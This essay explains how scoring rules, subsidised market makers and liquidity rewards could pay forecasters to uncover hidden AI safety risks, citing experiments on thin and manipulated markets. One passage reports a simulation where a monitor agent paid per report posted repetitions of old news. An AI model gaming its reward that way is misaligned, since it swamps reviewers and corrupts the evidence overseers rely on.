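So far the forecaster has cared only about average earnings. In an example from Liu and Saona, an analyst believes a project has a 75% chance of success and is paid under a quadratic scoring rule with a $100 maximum. Reporting 75% pays $93.75 if the project succeeds and $43.75 if it fails, or $81.25 on average. Reporting 50% pays $75 either way. An analyst who dislikes risk enough will report 50% to get the certain $75.

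Earlier research that Liu and Saona cite found that risk-averse forecasters generally report probabilities closer to even odds than their actual beliefs. When asked about a rare accident, they would therefore report a higher probability than they believe.

Some scoring rules keep people honest whatever their attitude to risk, but they elicit very little information. Liu and Saona proved that, on a yes-or-no question, a rule with fixed payments can do this only if it ignores the report or uses only whether the report puts the event above or below 50%. The safety incident falls below 50% whether its probability is 1.1%, 2% or 10%, so nobody would earn anything by investigating. A sponsor can still obtain exact probabilities by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize, since anyone who wants the prize prefers a better chance of it.

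The effect of risk aversion on effort is less predictable. In their second example, an assessment moves the analyst from even odds to either 75% or 25%, and the analyst earns $1,000 for predicting the outcome correctly. A risk-neutral analyst would spend up to $250 on the assessment. A moderately cautious one would spend up to $263, because the assessment makes the payment safer as well as larger on average. An extremely cautious analyst would spend almost nothing, since the worst case is a payment of zero with or without the assessment.

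In the running example, risk aversion mostly weakens the incentive to investigate. Under Liu and Saona's model of risk aversion, a forecaster who would only just refuse an even bet to win $100,000 or lose $50,000 would value the investigation at about $500 under the $245,000 rule, a quarter of its cost. The value is low because the investigation has only a one-in-ten chance of finding anything, and even then most of the reward is a one-in-ten chance of a large sum.

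Liu and Saona also derived the strongest rule for such a person. For this forecaster, a maximum payment of about $127,000 would be enough. The forecaster would receive nothing if they had reported less than 2% and the incident happened, and almost the full amount in every other case. The fear of losing a nearly certain payment makes the investigation worthwhile. The sponsor's maximum is about half what it was, but the expected payment rises from $6,900 to about $125,000.

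### What the sponsor has to know

A sponsor can use the quadratic rule without knowing the prior. Li and colleagues also showed that no single rule chosen without knowing the prior can guarantee more than 32 times what the quadratic rule does. To set the maximum, the sponsor still needs some idea of what the research costs and how far it might change a belief.

The sponsor also needs to know the prior to use the V-shaped rule, because the kink belongs at the prior. Li and colleagues proved that misplacing the kink by one percentage point costs at most $30 of the gain per $1,000 of maximum payment. On questions near even odds, where the gain can be several hundred dollars, a rough estimate of the prior is enough. For the safety incident, the whole gain is $8.16, so the bound does not rule out losing all of it. Putting the kink at 3% instead of 2% reduces the gain only to $7.22, but putting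 it at 1% eliminates the gain, because the forecaster will report something above 1% whether or not the investigation finds the warning sign.

Experts may not share a single prior. Murphy and colleagues asked experts what share of sales revenue from newly approved American drugs would come from AI-discovered ones in 2040. A quarter expected more than half, and another quarter expected less than a tenth. If the scoring rule had its kink at the median answer, many of these experts could do a good deal of research without moving their forecasts across it, and they would earn nothing for the effort.

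Paying participants to persuade one another did not close such gaps in the tournament between superforecasters and specialists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. But the payments did not reward new investigation, so the result is weak evidence about whether a steeper scoring rule would have led to any.

The rule for risk-averse forecasters requires the sponsor to know the most, because it depends on both the prior and the particular forecaster's risk aversion. A forecaster who misstated their risk aversion before the contract was drawn up could get better terms.

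Chen and Yu consider a sponsor who knows only a list of possibilities for what the research might reveal, and who wants the rule whose worst result on that list is best. They cap the expected payment rather than the maximum payment. For a finite list, the best curve consists of straight pieces, possibly with several kinks. If the forecaster can keep refining an estimate with many small pieces of evidence, smooth rules can again be best. The quadratic rule is best in one such model. In another, where each piece of evidence is like one more toss of a coin with an unknown bias, the logarithmic rule is best. It pays according to the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A sponsor with a fixed maximum cannot offer the logarithmic rule without restricting the reports, because a forecaster who gave zero probability to something that then happened would owe an unlimited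 amount.

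## Subsidised market makers and what a correction earns

A sponsor can afford the logarithmic rule if forecasters share it and pay in advance. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) proposed letting anyone replace the current estimate with their own. When the question resolves, they receive the new estimate's score and pay the old one's.

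Under the logarithmic rule, an estimate scores b × ln(r), where r is the probability it gave to what happened, ln is the natural logarithm and b is a sum of money chosen by the sponsor. Someone who moves the estimate of an event from p to q therefore receives

b × ln(q/p) if the event happens, and

b × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it does not.

One of these is always a loss, and the trader has to deposit enough to cover it before changing the estimate, so nobody can owe more than they have put in. Ruling an event out completely would take an unlimited deposit.

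Suppose b is $10,000 and the estimate for the safety incident is 2%. One trader raises it to 5%, and another raises it from 5% to 10%. If the incident happens, the first receives $9,163 and the second $6,931. The total of $16,094 is what one trader would have received for moving the estimate from 2% to 10%, because the first trader receives the score for 5% and the second pays it. The amount the sponsor pays depends only on the first and last estimates, however many people trade.

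The sponsor expects to lose money, so traders as a group can expect to gain. Chen and Pennock (2007), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, point out that this avoids the no-trade theorems, and that such a market can incorporate information from even a single trader. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, says the scheme becomes a simple scoring rule in a thin market and an automated market maker in a thick one.

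### Shares, prices and the liquidity parameter

Traders usually see shares and prices rather than scores. A computer program sells the usual one-dollar Yes and No shares. If traders hold Y of the first and N of the second, the program's cost function is

C = b × ln(exp(Y/b) + exp(N/b)).

A trader pays the difference between C after the trade and C before it. The price of a Yes share is the cost of a very small further purchase, per share:

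exp(Y/b) / (exp(Y/b) + exp(N/b)).

The Yes and No prices always add to a dollar. To open the market with Yes at 2 cents and b at $10,000, the sponsor starts the count as if traders already held 38,918 No shares, which makes C $39,120. A trader who then buys 16,946 Yes shares raises C to $39,972 and the Yes price to 10 cents. The trader pays the difference in C, $852, or about 5 cents a share. If the incident happens, the shares pay $16,946, which leaves the same $16,094 profit as before.

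The liquidity parameter b sets the depth of the market. At a price of p, the program offers b/(p(1 − p)) shares per dollar of price movement. With b at $10,000, a one-cent move takes about 5,100 shares when the price is 2 cents, 1,100 when it is 10 cents and 400 when it is 50 cents. The order book in the running example had 625 shares per one-cent move at every price.

The parameter b also limits the sponsor's loss. The sponsor loses the most when traders push the price of the correct outcome from its starting price, p, almost to a dollar, which costs the sponsor b × ln(1/p). With n outcomes that start out equally likely, the limit is b × ln(n). If b is $10,000, the sponsor of a yes-or-no market that opens at even odds can lose at most $6,931. If "yes" opens at 2%, the sponsor can lose up to $39,120 if the incident happens and up to $202 if it does not.

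### The reward for a correction

How far should an informed trader move the price? As *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) explains, a trader who is indifferent to risk and considers only the current trade will stop exactly when the price equals their belief. If that belief q is correct, the expected profit is

b × [q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))].

The expression in brackets is the relative entropy of q with respect to p, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. It is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise. *LOPMM* (2026) derives the same expression for the market maker's average loss, since the trader's profit comes from the sponsor.

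A trader who finds the warning sign moves the price from 2% to 10%. The relative entropy between those two probabilities is 0.0843, so with b at $10,000 the trader's expected profit is $843, compared with $200 from the order book. An investigator who finds nothing lowers the price from 2% to 1.1% and expects $24. Before investigating, an outsider can therefore expect about $106 (0.1 × $843 + 0.9 × $24), still far below the $2,000 cost of investigating.

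For a small error e, the relative entropy is close to e²/(2p(1 − p)). Setting b times this equal to the cost of information c gives a break-even error of about

√(2p(1 − p)c/b).

With b at $10,000 and costs of $50, traders will leave errors of up to 5 percentage points uncorrected at a price of 50%, but only up to about 1.4 points at a price of 2%. This helps an overseer, because most questions about catastrophes have low prices. As with the order book, halving the break-even error requires four times the subsidy.

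The approximation is poor for large upward corrections from a low price. It puts the value of the warning sign at $1,633, nearly twice the correct figure. It gives a break-even error of about 9 points at a cost of $2,000, but the true figure is about 14.

### What the sponsor risks and what it spends

To raise the investigator's expected profit to $2,000, the sponsor has to set b at about $189,000. The worst-case loss is then about $739,000, but the average loss is only $2,000 if the investigation is the only source of news. There is a 1% chance that the investigator finds the sign and the incident happens, in which case the sponsor loses $304,000. It is much likelier that the investigator finds the sign and no incident follows, in which case the sponsor gains $16,085.

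The sponsor will also pay for any further evidence that other people bring. Hanson showed that the expected cost is largest if traders eventually become certain of the outcome. It then equals b times the entropy of the starting estimate, −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p), or about $18,500 here. But the sponsor must have enough money available to cover the worst outcome. If the platform demands the full $739,000 as a deposit that earns nothing, a year's interest at 4% would cost the sponsor almost $30,000, which is more than the most it expects to spend on information.

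Hanson also advises the sponsor to open the market at its own best estimate. If the sponsor opened this market at 50%, the first person to repeat the public estimate of 2% would expect to earn about $112,000.

One subsidy can cover many related questions. An overseer might want to know how likely an incident is if a company releases a model without outside testing. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers. Since ln(1,024) is ten times ln(2), a market on all the combinations has the same worst-case loss as ten separate markets that open at even odds. Hanson proved that, with three or more outcomes, only the logarithmic rule lets people bet on one event given a second without changing the estimate of the second. But calculating the prices can be very slow when there are many combinations.

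If the sponsor knows whom to ask and can check the work, it may be cheaper to pay an expert directly, since the investigation costs $2,000 and needs no reserve. But a flat fee does not depend on the quality of the answer. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016) reports that DAGGRE, a forecasting site funded by an American intelligence research agency, had about 300 users a month and paid them $3,000 a month with no performance pay. A subsidised market is more useful when the sponsor does not know who has the information, because it pays whoever supplies it and pays nothing for repeating the public estimate.

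### Spreading the subsidy over prices

Chen and Pennock proved that, for a given worst-case loss, no market maker in a broad class can be deeper than another at every price. They also found the smallest worst-case loss that guarantees a given minimum depth. In a market that starts at even odds, a sponsor must risk at least about $7,800 to guarantee the running example's depth of 625 shares per one-cent price move at every price. With the logarithmic market maker, the sponsor must risk about $10,800 but gets more depth away from even odds.

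The sponsor can also put all the depth at one price. Suppose it offers only 250,000 Yes shares, at 2 cents each. A trader who has seen the warning sign would buy them all and expect to make $20,000. Since the sign turns up one time in ten, an investigator would expect to make exactly $2,000 before looking. The most the sponsor can lose is $245,000. This is the V-shaped rule again, except that the trader pays $5,000 for the shares, so the sponsor no longer pays people for doing nothing.

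| Way of covering the $2,000 investigation | Most the sponsor can owe | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scoring rule | $2.8 million | $2.76 million |
| V-shaped scoring rule | $245,000 | $6,900 |
| Logarithmic market maker | $739,000 | $2,000 |
| Single offer at 2 cents | $245,000 | $2,000 |

The single offer is the cheapest, but it gives the overseer the least information. The buyer takes all the shares whether they think the probability is 10% or 60%, and the next informed trader has nothing to buy. The logarithmic market maker costs more because traders can still make corrections at every price.

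To match the subsidy to the way news arrives, Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu (2026), in *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets*, design market makers that lose the same fraction of their value per unit of news at every price. A market maker's value here is the value of its holdings at the current price. When news arrives and a trader corrects the price, some of this value passes to that trader. For the logarithmic market maker, the value is b times the entropy of the price. With b at $10,000, it is $980 at a price of 2% and $6,931 at 50%.

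The right design depends on how the probability moves. Suppose it moves like a team's chance of winning as the score changes. A constant-product market maker, a common design that keeps the product of its Yes and No holdings fixed, then loses value more than twice as fast at 2% as at 50%, relative to what it holds. Outsiders who supply the money therefore have a reason to withdraw it when the price falls to around 2%, which is where many questions about AI accidents start. The uniform design removes that reason because it loses value at the same relative rate at every price. It also has the smallest worst-case rate of loss of any possible design.

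The model assumes that probabilities move continuously as news arrives gradually, whereas a hidden warning sign would raise the estimate from 2% to 10% in one jump. An overseer also may not want every price treated alike. A regulator who would act at 5% cares most about errors around that figure. Moallemi and colleagues note that a designer could concentrate the subsidy where decisions are most sensitive to the probability.

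### Spreading the subsidy over time

The sponsor can also vary the market's depth over time. Once the loss rate is the same at every price, Moallemi and colleagues can calculate how much liquidity to provide on each date so that expected losses follow a chosen schedule. In their worked example, news arrives faster as the deadline approaches, and the sponsor is willing to lose an average of a quarter of its initial money.

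To lose money at a steady rate, the sponsor keeps liquidity proportional to the square root of the remaining time, so at the halfway point the market has about 71% of its original depth. A front-loaded schedule with the same total expected loss starts with twice as much liquidity and spends two-thirds of that loss in the first half of the period, compared with half under the steady schedule. For a question about whether an incident will happen within a year, the front-loaded schedule would pay people more for warnings that leave time to act.

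### Rewards for posting orders

The large platforms do not run on subsidised market makers. Polymarket started with an automated market maker but moved to an order book. Aldridge (2026) argues in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* that an automated market maker is worth its cost when counterparties are scarce, and that an order book suffices once enough traders arrive.

Polymarket subsidises its order book by paying people to post orders. Its *Liquidity Rewards* gives the formula, which scores orders by their size and their distance from the midpoint. The platform samples the book once a minute and divides a daily pot according to the scores. Each market has a maximum distance, and orders beyond it earn nothing. If the maximum is 3 cents, an order 1 cent from the midpoint scores four-ninths of its size, and an order 2 cents away scores one-ninth. When the midpoint is below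 10 cents or above 90, only people who post both buy and sell orders score.

The formula rewards people for posting orders, whether or not they are right. These are the people who stand to lose to informed traders, whereas the logarithmic market maker pays informed traders directly. Rewarding posted orders suits a sponsor who wants a fixed daily bill. But people can cancel their orders as soon as they suspect that someone knows more than they do, which leaves the sponsor without depth when it is most needed.

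In 2025, the Polymarket trader who complained about the thin market on the Mathematical Olympiad proposed raising $55,000 for better rewards on AI questions. The money would have paid $30 a day on each of ten markets for six months. Polymarket was spending about $17,000 a day on rewards across the site, with individual markets receiving anything from $1 to $5,000. It had about 25 AI markets, most of which the trader found uninteresting. The trader guessed that $30 a day would increase liquidity significantly, with diminishing returns above that. (The trader also stood to profit from larger rewards and offered to stay out of the sponsored markets.)

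Rewards of $30 a day would probably not have been enough to get the running example investigated. Suppose the people posting offers are willing to sell at 3 cents. To give the investigator an expected $2,000, they must offer about 286,000 shares, which ties up $277,000 as cover. Over six months they would share about $5,500 in rewards and lose $2,000 on average to the investigator. Few people would take a 1% risk of losing almost everything to earn the remaining $3,500, a return of 1.3%. For questions that someone can research in an hour, $30 a day might well be enough.

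The trader argued that posting orders on AI questions would be fairly safe, because the probability of an important event within a year does not usually change much from hour to hour. That may be true when news is public, but a private warning sign is the kind of sudden change that would catch the trader unprepared.

The trader's post doesn't mention a funder, but Polymarket has since built the mechanism the trader asked for. TradeInformer's *What are Sponsor Rewards on Polymarket and how do they work?* reported the launch of a scheme that lets outsiders add to the platform's own rewards. Van Haaster's *Polymarket Opens the Pipes* described a version that lets anyone sponsor depth on any market. A philanthropist could now carry out the trader's proposal without special arrangements.

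Sponsors do not always choose important questions. The data company Telonex reports that on 17 February 2026 someone added about $70,000 in rewards to a viral market about the return of Jesus. That was more than the trader had wanted for ten AI markets over six months. Polymarket itself set aside $1 million one August for markets on cryptocurrency prices, more than half of it for questions that settle within five minutes.

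### A simulation of where the money helps

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Market Is the Reward*, simulated a sponsor who has to divide a budget between liquidity and other needs. Each simulated world had up to 60 contracts on whether a dataset would come out within 12 days. A shared budget of 400 units funded a monitor to search for evidence, a logarithmic market maker to provide liquidity, and a reviewer to check how each contract should resolve. Ten traders had strong AI agents acting for them, ten had weak ones, and ten traded slowly on their own private signals.

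The researchers scored each world by how much the final prices improved on the starting estimates, minus a penalty for contracts that resolved wrongly. They then made the parts of the system ideal one at a time, averaging the results over 40 held-out worlds. Ideal liquidity raised the score by 0.37 if it came first but had almost no effect (−0.03) if it came after the other improvements. Better information, by contrast, added 0.09 if it came first and 0.33 if it came last. Evidence does little to improve a price until people can trade on it, so a sponsor who tested better monitoring in a thin market might wrongly conclude that monitoring was useless.

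Paying the monitor for each report, rather than only for new evidence, encouraged it to post repetitions of old news, and the reviewer had to spend effort sorting through them. Wrongly resolved contracts rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per world, with increases in 34 of the 40 worlds. The researchers acknowledge that the large number of repetitions resulted largely from how they built the simulation. When they had two Claude models read invented news stories in six of the worlds, the repetitions hardly changed the models' forecasts.

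Choosing all the settings together raised the score to 4.69, from 2.62 when each part was optimised for its own goal. Optimised separately, the market maker minimised its losses by using the smallest b available, the opposite of what a sponsor wants. But most of the improvement came from collecting orders and trading them at a single price, which protected the slow traders.

Chen and colleagues set every parameter themselves, so the results indicate the direction of these effects but not their size in a real market. They did not compare the market with a simpler way of combining forecasts. They consider the case for a market weakest when cooperative people will share their judgements for little pay, and strongest when information is hard to obtain and scattered among people who may withhold it.

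### The drawbacks of a deep subsidy

Brahma, Das and Magdon-Ismail (2010) repeat a description of choosing b as a "black art", because one number controls the sponsor's risk, the depth of the market and how quickly prices adapt. If b is only $1,000, an uninformed trader can raise the estimated probability of the safety incident from 2% to 5.3% by spending $34. If b is too large, prices barely move and the operator takes on a large subsidy (*Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets*, 2025).

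At the $189,000 needed to pay for the investigation, the holder of the warning sign must spend $16,085 to bring the price to 10 cents. A trader with only $5,000 can bring it to just 4.6 cents, and an overseer cannot tell whether that trader stopped for lack of evidence or lack of money. Lack of money is a greater problem for an investigator who finds nothing, because lowering the price to 1.1 cents means risking $111,000 to win $1,706. An investigator with $20,000 can make only part of that trade, which reduces the expected profit from $453 to $160, and the investigation no longer covers its cost.

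Four people with $5,000 each who all know about the warning sign can together take the price to 10%. *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (2015) identifies the conditions under which traders' budgets add up like this. Under those conditions, a designer can choose b based on the total money available, without knowing how it is divided. But if only one employee has seen the sign, the total is whatever that employee can afford to lose.

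A market maker that learns from trades could reduce the subsidy. *Comparing Prediction Market Structures, With an Application to Market Making* (Brahma, Das and Magdon-Ismail, 2010) tested one that widens the gap between its buying and selling prices when trading suggests that something has changed. Participants watched a dot wander across a screen and traded on its horizontal and vertical movements in two markets at once, one run by the learning market maker and the other by the logarithmic rule. The learning market maker had steadier prices and smaller expected losses for the same liquidity. But its losses have no guaranteed limit, so it is risky for a sponsor with a fixed budget.

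A larger subsidy also increases the potential profit for someone who can cause the event. With b at $189,000, an employee able to trigger the safety incident could buy shares first and collect up to $739,000, the sponsor's worst-case loss. Chen and colleagues recommend against listing contracts that create such incentives.

More money also does not stop people from waiting to trade. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) cites a proof that honest, immediate trading is an equilibrium under the logarithmic rule if the traders' information is independent given the outcome, as when two testers run separate checks whose errors are unrelated. But traders with complementary information still have a reason to wait.

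The two employees described earlier hold facts that separately raise the estimate to 3% and together raise it to 10%. With b at $10,000, the first to trade expects to earn $22 and the second $530. Raising b to $100,000 multiplies both figures by ten, so going second is still about 24 times as profitable. A sponsor could try to reward speed by reducing b over time, but to make the second trade pay no more than the first, it would have to cut b to about a twenty-fourth of its starting value between the two trades.

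## What thin markets show in practice

Traders can be expected to leave a small error alone if the reward for correcting it is not worth the effort. Researchers can test this by planting errors in real markets and watching whether anyone corrects them.

### Planted errors

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) planted errors on Manifold, a play-money site. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought Yes shares in one group until the price rose by 5 percentage points, bought No shares in another until it fell by 5 points, and left the third alone. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days, and once more after 60 days.

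The markets were thin, with an average of 27 traders each. The researchers left out any that would have cost more than 200 mana, or $2, to move by 5 points. Artificial intelligence was the most common subject, with 103 markets, about twice as many as American politics.

The trades opened a gap of 10 points between the average prices of the raised and lowered markets. More than half of it was still there two months later:

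| Time since the trades | Remaining gap | Share of the error corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

A few markets had resolved by the sixtieth day, which removes a planted error automatically. In the 771 still open, traders had corrected 41%.

Traders had little reason to correct prices quickly. In a market at even odds that cost the full $2 to move, a trader who restored the old price could expect to earn about 10 mana, or ten cents, and the reward was smaller in markets that cost less to move. Anyone could see the jump on the price chart, but few people will open a chart for ten cents. Computer programs do a large share of the trading on Manifold and can collect such sums at almost no cost, so they may have done much of the correcting that did happen.

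Besides small rewards, errors may persist because traders treat the price as evidence. A trader who sees a price jump from 40% to 45% may reasonably suspect that the buyer knew something. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated markets in which traders had fixed opinions and limited money. When traders ignored the price in forming their opinions, a market of 11 eventually reversed about 40% of a planted error, and a market of 61 reversed 82%. When traders adopted the market price as their opinion, they reversed none of it.

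Recent trading made the most difference to how well real markets recovered. In markets where someone had traded in the day before the shock, 51% of the error was gone within a week, compared with 19% in other markets. Markets with an above-median number of traders recovered by 33%, and the rest by 17%. Recovery was 47% for questions that also appeared on Metaculus, a forecasting site where nobody bets, and 23% for other questions. Metaculus gave traders an outside estimate to check the price against. An overseer who publishes an independent estimate might therefore make a thin market more accurate without adding money.

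These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result, because the researchers did not choose at random which markets would be busy. Only the difference for recent trading was significant at the usual 5% level.

Real money made little difference to how well markets corrected errors. In a follow-up, Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices by 4 points in each of 110 Manifold markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars. Each trade cost $15.72 on average, and at even odds, reversing a trade of that size would earn about 60 cents. After six days, traders had corrected 42% of the error. That is faster than in the main experiment, but the sample was small and the markets were busier. Among markets with recent trading, the play-money ones recovered at least as well.

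Errors can disappear much faster. In a 1998 experiment that Rasooly and Rozzi describe, Colin Camerer placed large bets on racehorses and cancelled them shortly before the race, and the effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. But racetrack bettors see similar races every day and may largely agree on what the odds should be, while few people have a settled opinion about the chance of an accident at a particular AI laboratory.

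An estimate that misses a hidden danger would probably be harder to correct than the errors Rasooly and Rozzi planted. Their trades caused a visible jump in the price, but there is no such jump when an estimate is wrong because nobody has investigated.

### When someone wants the price to be wrong

Rasooly and Rozzi did not care where the prices ended up, but an AI company might. If regulators or insurers consult a market on the company's risk, the company has a reason to spend money keeping the price low.

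Early experiments suggested that attempts to manipulate prices would fail. Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter (2006) ran laboratory markets in an asset with three possible values. Half of the traders knew one value that the asset would not have, and the other half knew another, so together they knew the answer. In some sessions, some traders also received a bonus that depended on the median price, which gave them a reason to push it up. The other traders knew about the bonus and allowed for it. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) reports that this manipulation had no effect.

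In 2009, Hanson and Oprea argued that a manipulator can make prices more accurate, because the money the manipulator stands to lose gives other people a reason to become informed.

In the running example, the public estimate is 2% and a warning sign would raise it to 10%. Suppose the company offers 100,000 Yes shares at 2 cents to stop the price from rising. An employee who has seen the warning sign could buy them all and expect to make $8,000, forty times as much as they could expect to make from the ordinary order book.

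But the company's offer helps only if someone has the information and can trade on it. If only employees who cannot trade have seen the warning sign, the shares go unsold and the price stays at 2 cents. To make the $2,000 investigation worthwhile for an outsider, the company would have to offer 250,000 shares, as the sponsor did in the previous section. It can hold the price down with far fewer if it faces only small buyers, and it can cancel its offers when a larger buyer appears. The outsider also needs to know about the offer before deciding whether to investigate, and a company manipulating the price has no reason to publicize its offer.

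Pushing a low price lower costs even less. With 625 shares on offer at each one-cent step, the company could bring the price from 2 cents to 1 cent at an expected loss of about $3. Anyone who pushed it back up would expect to earn the same $3. The company's benefit from looking safe comes from outside the market and could be worth millions.

Deck and colleagues tested a manipulator of this kind in an experiment. Eight traders bought and sold an asset worth either 100 or nothing, and each had a private hint that was right two times in three. In 16 of the 20 trading periods, they were joined by a manipulator who knew the true value and held a third of all the money in the market. The manipulator's pay depended on how much money observers, who could watch the market but not trade, bet on the wrong outcome. The manipulator's own trading profits and losses did not affect it.

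Without manipulators, average prices had a correlation of 0.69 with the best estimate from all eight hints, although they were often far too high when that estimate was low. Giving traders more cash without adding a manipulator produced a correlation of 0.59. With manipulators, the correlation fell to 0.02, so prices contained essentially no information, but observers who were new to the experiment still followed them.

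The researchers deliberately favoured the manipulator, and they ran only one session under each set of rules. Their traders also could not bring in more money or a better-informed friend, as people in a real market can. The traders knew that a manipulator might be present but not which way that person would push the price. It is easier to guess that a company would want a low price on its own risk. People could discount that price, but they would not know by how much, because it would also be low if the company were safe.

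An overseer might still learn something from a manipulated market. Deck and colleagues found that the manipulators mainly affected completed trades, while unaccepted offers remained informative. The overseer should therefore look at the whole order book, not just the last price.

### Accuracy on the large platforms

Most evidence on real markets comes from comparing past prices with outcomes. By that standard, prices on Polymarket and Kalshi are usually informative where people trade a lot. In *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets*, Mancino, Sevim and colleagues (2026) started with the 1,000 Polymarket markets with the highest volume between January 2024 and March 2026, and could score 679 of them. In 515 of those, the price a week before resolution was within 25 percentage points of the outcome, and the average error in those 515 was about 3 points.

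Polymarket had more than 600,000 markets in that period, so the initial sample included fewer than two in every thousand. Mancino and colleagues say their result applies to deep markets, not to the whole platform, so it is weak evidence about a market on an obscure AI safety question.

A small minority of traders seems to account for most of the accuracy of prediction markets. Gomez-Cram's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* summarises research with three colleagues on 1.7 million Polymarket accounts, which traded $13.7 billion between 2023 and 2025. The data covered 98,906 events, according to The Jerusalem Post. About 3% of the accounts made consistent profits, and their trades did most to bring prices closer to the truth. Other people did most of the trading without improving accuracy, and their losses funded the informed minority's profits.

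To separate skill from luck, the researchers compared the direction of people's trades with that of random trades. LeCompte, in *Wisdom of a Few?*, reports that 44% of the traders classed as skilled still counted as skilled in data that the researchers had not used to select them. That is far more than chance would produce from a group making up 3% of accounts, but most of the apparent experts did not repeat their success.

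These findings are encouraging in one respect, because a market on AI risk may need only a few good traders. But on Polymarket, those traders' profits come from the losses of a much larger number of people. On an AI question, a sponsor might have to supply that money instead.

The informed traders also need money of their own. In Siemroth's theory, people with more to invest have a stronger incentive to acquire information and also move the price further, so a few wealthy traders can make a market accurate. The theory suits subjects that anyone can research, but it is less useful for a laboratory's secrets, because the person who sees an alarming test result may not have much to invest.

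### What low prices mean

Questions about catastrophes usually have low prices, and Kalshi's record is worst at low prices. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) covers 313,972 prices on 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025. It counts the Yes and No sides of each trade separately, so there are about 157,000 distinct observations. Events with higher prices generally happened more often. But people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit.

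Economists call this the favourite–longshot bias, after a similar pattern in horse racing. If buyers lose 60% of their money on 5-cent contracts, those contracts pay out about one time in fifty, ignoring fees, rather than the one in twenty implied by their price. Bürgi and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a model where traders disagreed modestly and slightly overestimated small probabilities.

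Traders have only a weak incentive to remove the bias. Someone who sells a Yes contract for 5 cents when it is worth 2 has to put up 95 cents to earn an expected 3, and loses all 95 if the event happens.

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) found a related distortion in 353 million trades across 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. Prices long before resolution tended to be too close to 50%, especially in politics. A political contract trading at 70 cents a week before resolution corresponded to a probability of about 83%. Le's average adjustment for Kalshi trades made more than a month ahead would put the probability for a 10-cent contract at about 5%. Weather prices, however, were too extreme in the last two days before resolution.

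An overseer who sees a price of 2% on an AI accident should therefore suspect, if anything, that it is too high. But neither study covers such questions well. Bürgi and colleagues left out contracts with less than $1,000 of trading, and Le left out prices below 5 cents and markets with fewer than ten trades. Le's Kalshi categories were sports, politics, cryptocurrency, finance, weather and entertainment, with none for AI.

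These studies also have a more basic limit, which is that a market can be calibrated without anyone having investigated anything. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a probability of 2% happen 2% of the time. Suppose 1,000 companies like the one in the running example each have a price of 2%. A hundred of them have the hidden warning sign and a 10% chance of an incident, and the other 900 have a chance of about 1.1%. Around 20 incidents will happen, so the prices are calibrated, but about half of those incidents will be at the hundred companies that an investigation would have identified.

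This also explains how Manifold can have a good record while 5-point errors persist for months. If half the markets at 40% should be at 35% and the other half at 45%, the events still happen 40% of the time. The errors add only 0.0025 to the average squared error, which is easy to overlook because even a correct forecast of 40% has an average squared error of 0.24.

### Trading volume and accuracy

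The evidence is mixed on whether markets with more trading have smaller errors, as they should if money makes prices accurate. Asterisk examined several thousand potentially useful markets on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that higher volume went with greater accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample. Shorter markets showed no statistically significant relationship.

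An older study, *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency* (Tetlock, 2008), raises more doubts. It used three years of data from TradeSports, an exchange where people bet on sports and on daily movements in share indices. It measured liquidity by the gap between bid and ask prices, the number of shares on offer, and trading volume. Markets that were more liquid by any of these measures were not better calibrated. On financial questions, extra liquidity also kept prices closer to 50%, which made them less informative about the outcome.

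Tetlock's explanation is that some people post offers without considering that better-informed traders might accept them. Those offers lost money on average when news was arriving. A large stock of such offers can delay price changes, because informed traders have to accept all of them before the price moves. If they have little money, they may run out before the price is right.

This result does not show that thin markets are reliable. Tetlock's sample covered ball games and share indices, which many people follow closely, and nearly all of the uncertainty disappeared within a day. Tetlock also excluded markets with less than $100 of trading, less than $100 on offer, or a gap of more than 10 points between bid and ask. So the study compares busy markets with moderately busy ones on questions where information is easy to get, whereas extra liquidity matters most when it pays for research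 that nobody would otherwise do.

Volume and accuracy are hard to relate partly because some questions are easier than others. Mancino and colleagues counted a price as informative only if it was within 25 points of the outcome. A week before the 2024 American election, Polymarket gave Donald Trump a 66.7% chance of winning, so the price did not count as informative even though he won. A perfect forecaster of a close election would have failed the same test. Close contests also attract bettors, so high volume can accompany large errors that nobody could have avoided.

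Whether popular markets did better depends on how we weight them. Among the quarter of markets that drew the most attention, 89% passed the test, compared with 71% of the rest. If we weight the markets by the money traded in them, the popular ones did worse (65% compared with 73%), largely because of the presidential election.

Timing creates another difficulty. Mancino and colleagues ranked markets by total volume but took the price from a week before they ended, so some of the money arrived too late to affect that price. Volume may also rise because the answer is becoming obvious, in which case accuracy and trading increase together without either causing the other.

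An accurate price may need no trades. If a market maker offers to trade at 2% and everyone agrees that 2% is right, nobody has a reason to buy or sell. Heavy trading can mean that people disagree, or that they enjoy betting. The offers on display are also ambiguous, because people withdraw them when they expect important news. Tetlock tried to avoid these problems by using changes in liquidity that came from unrelated events, such as a basketball game that brought more people to the exchange.

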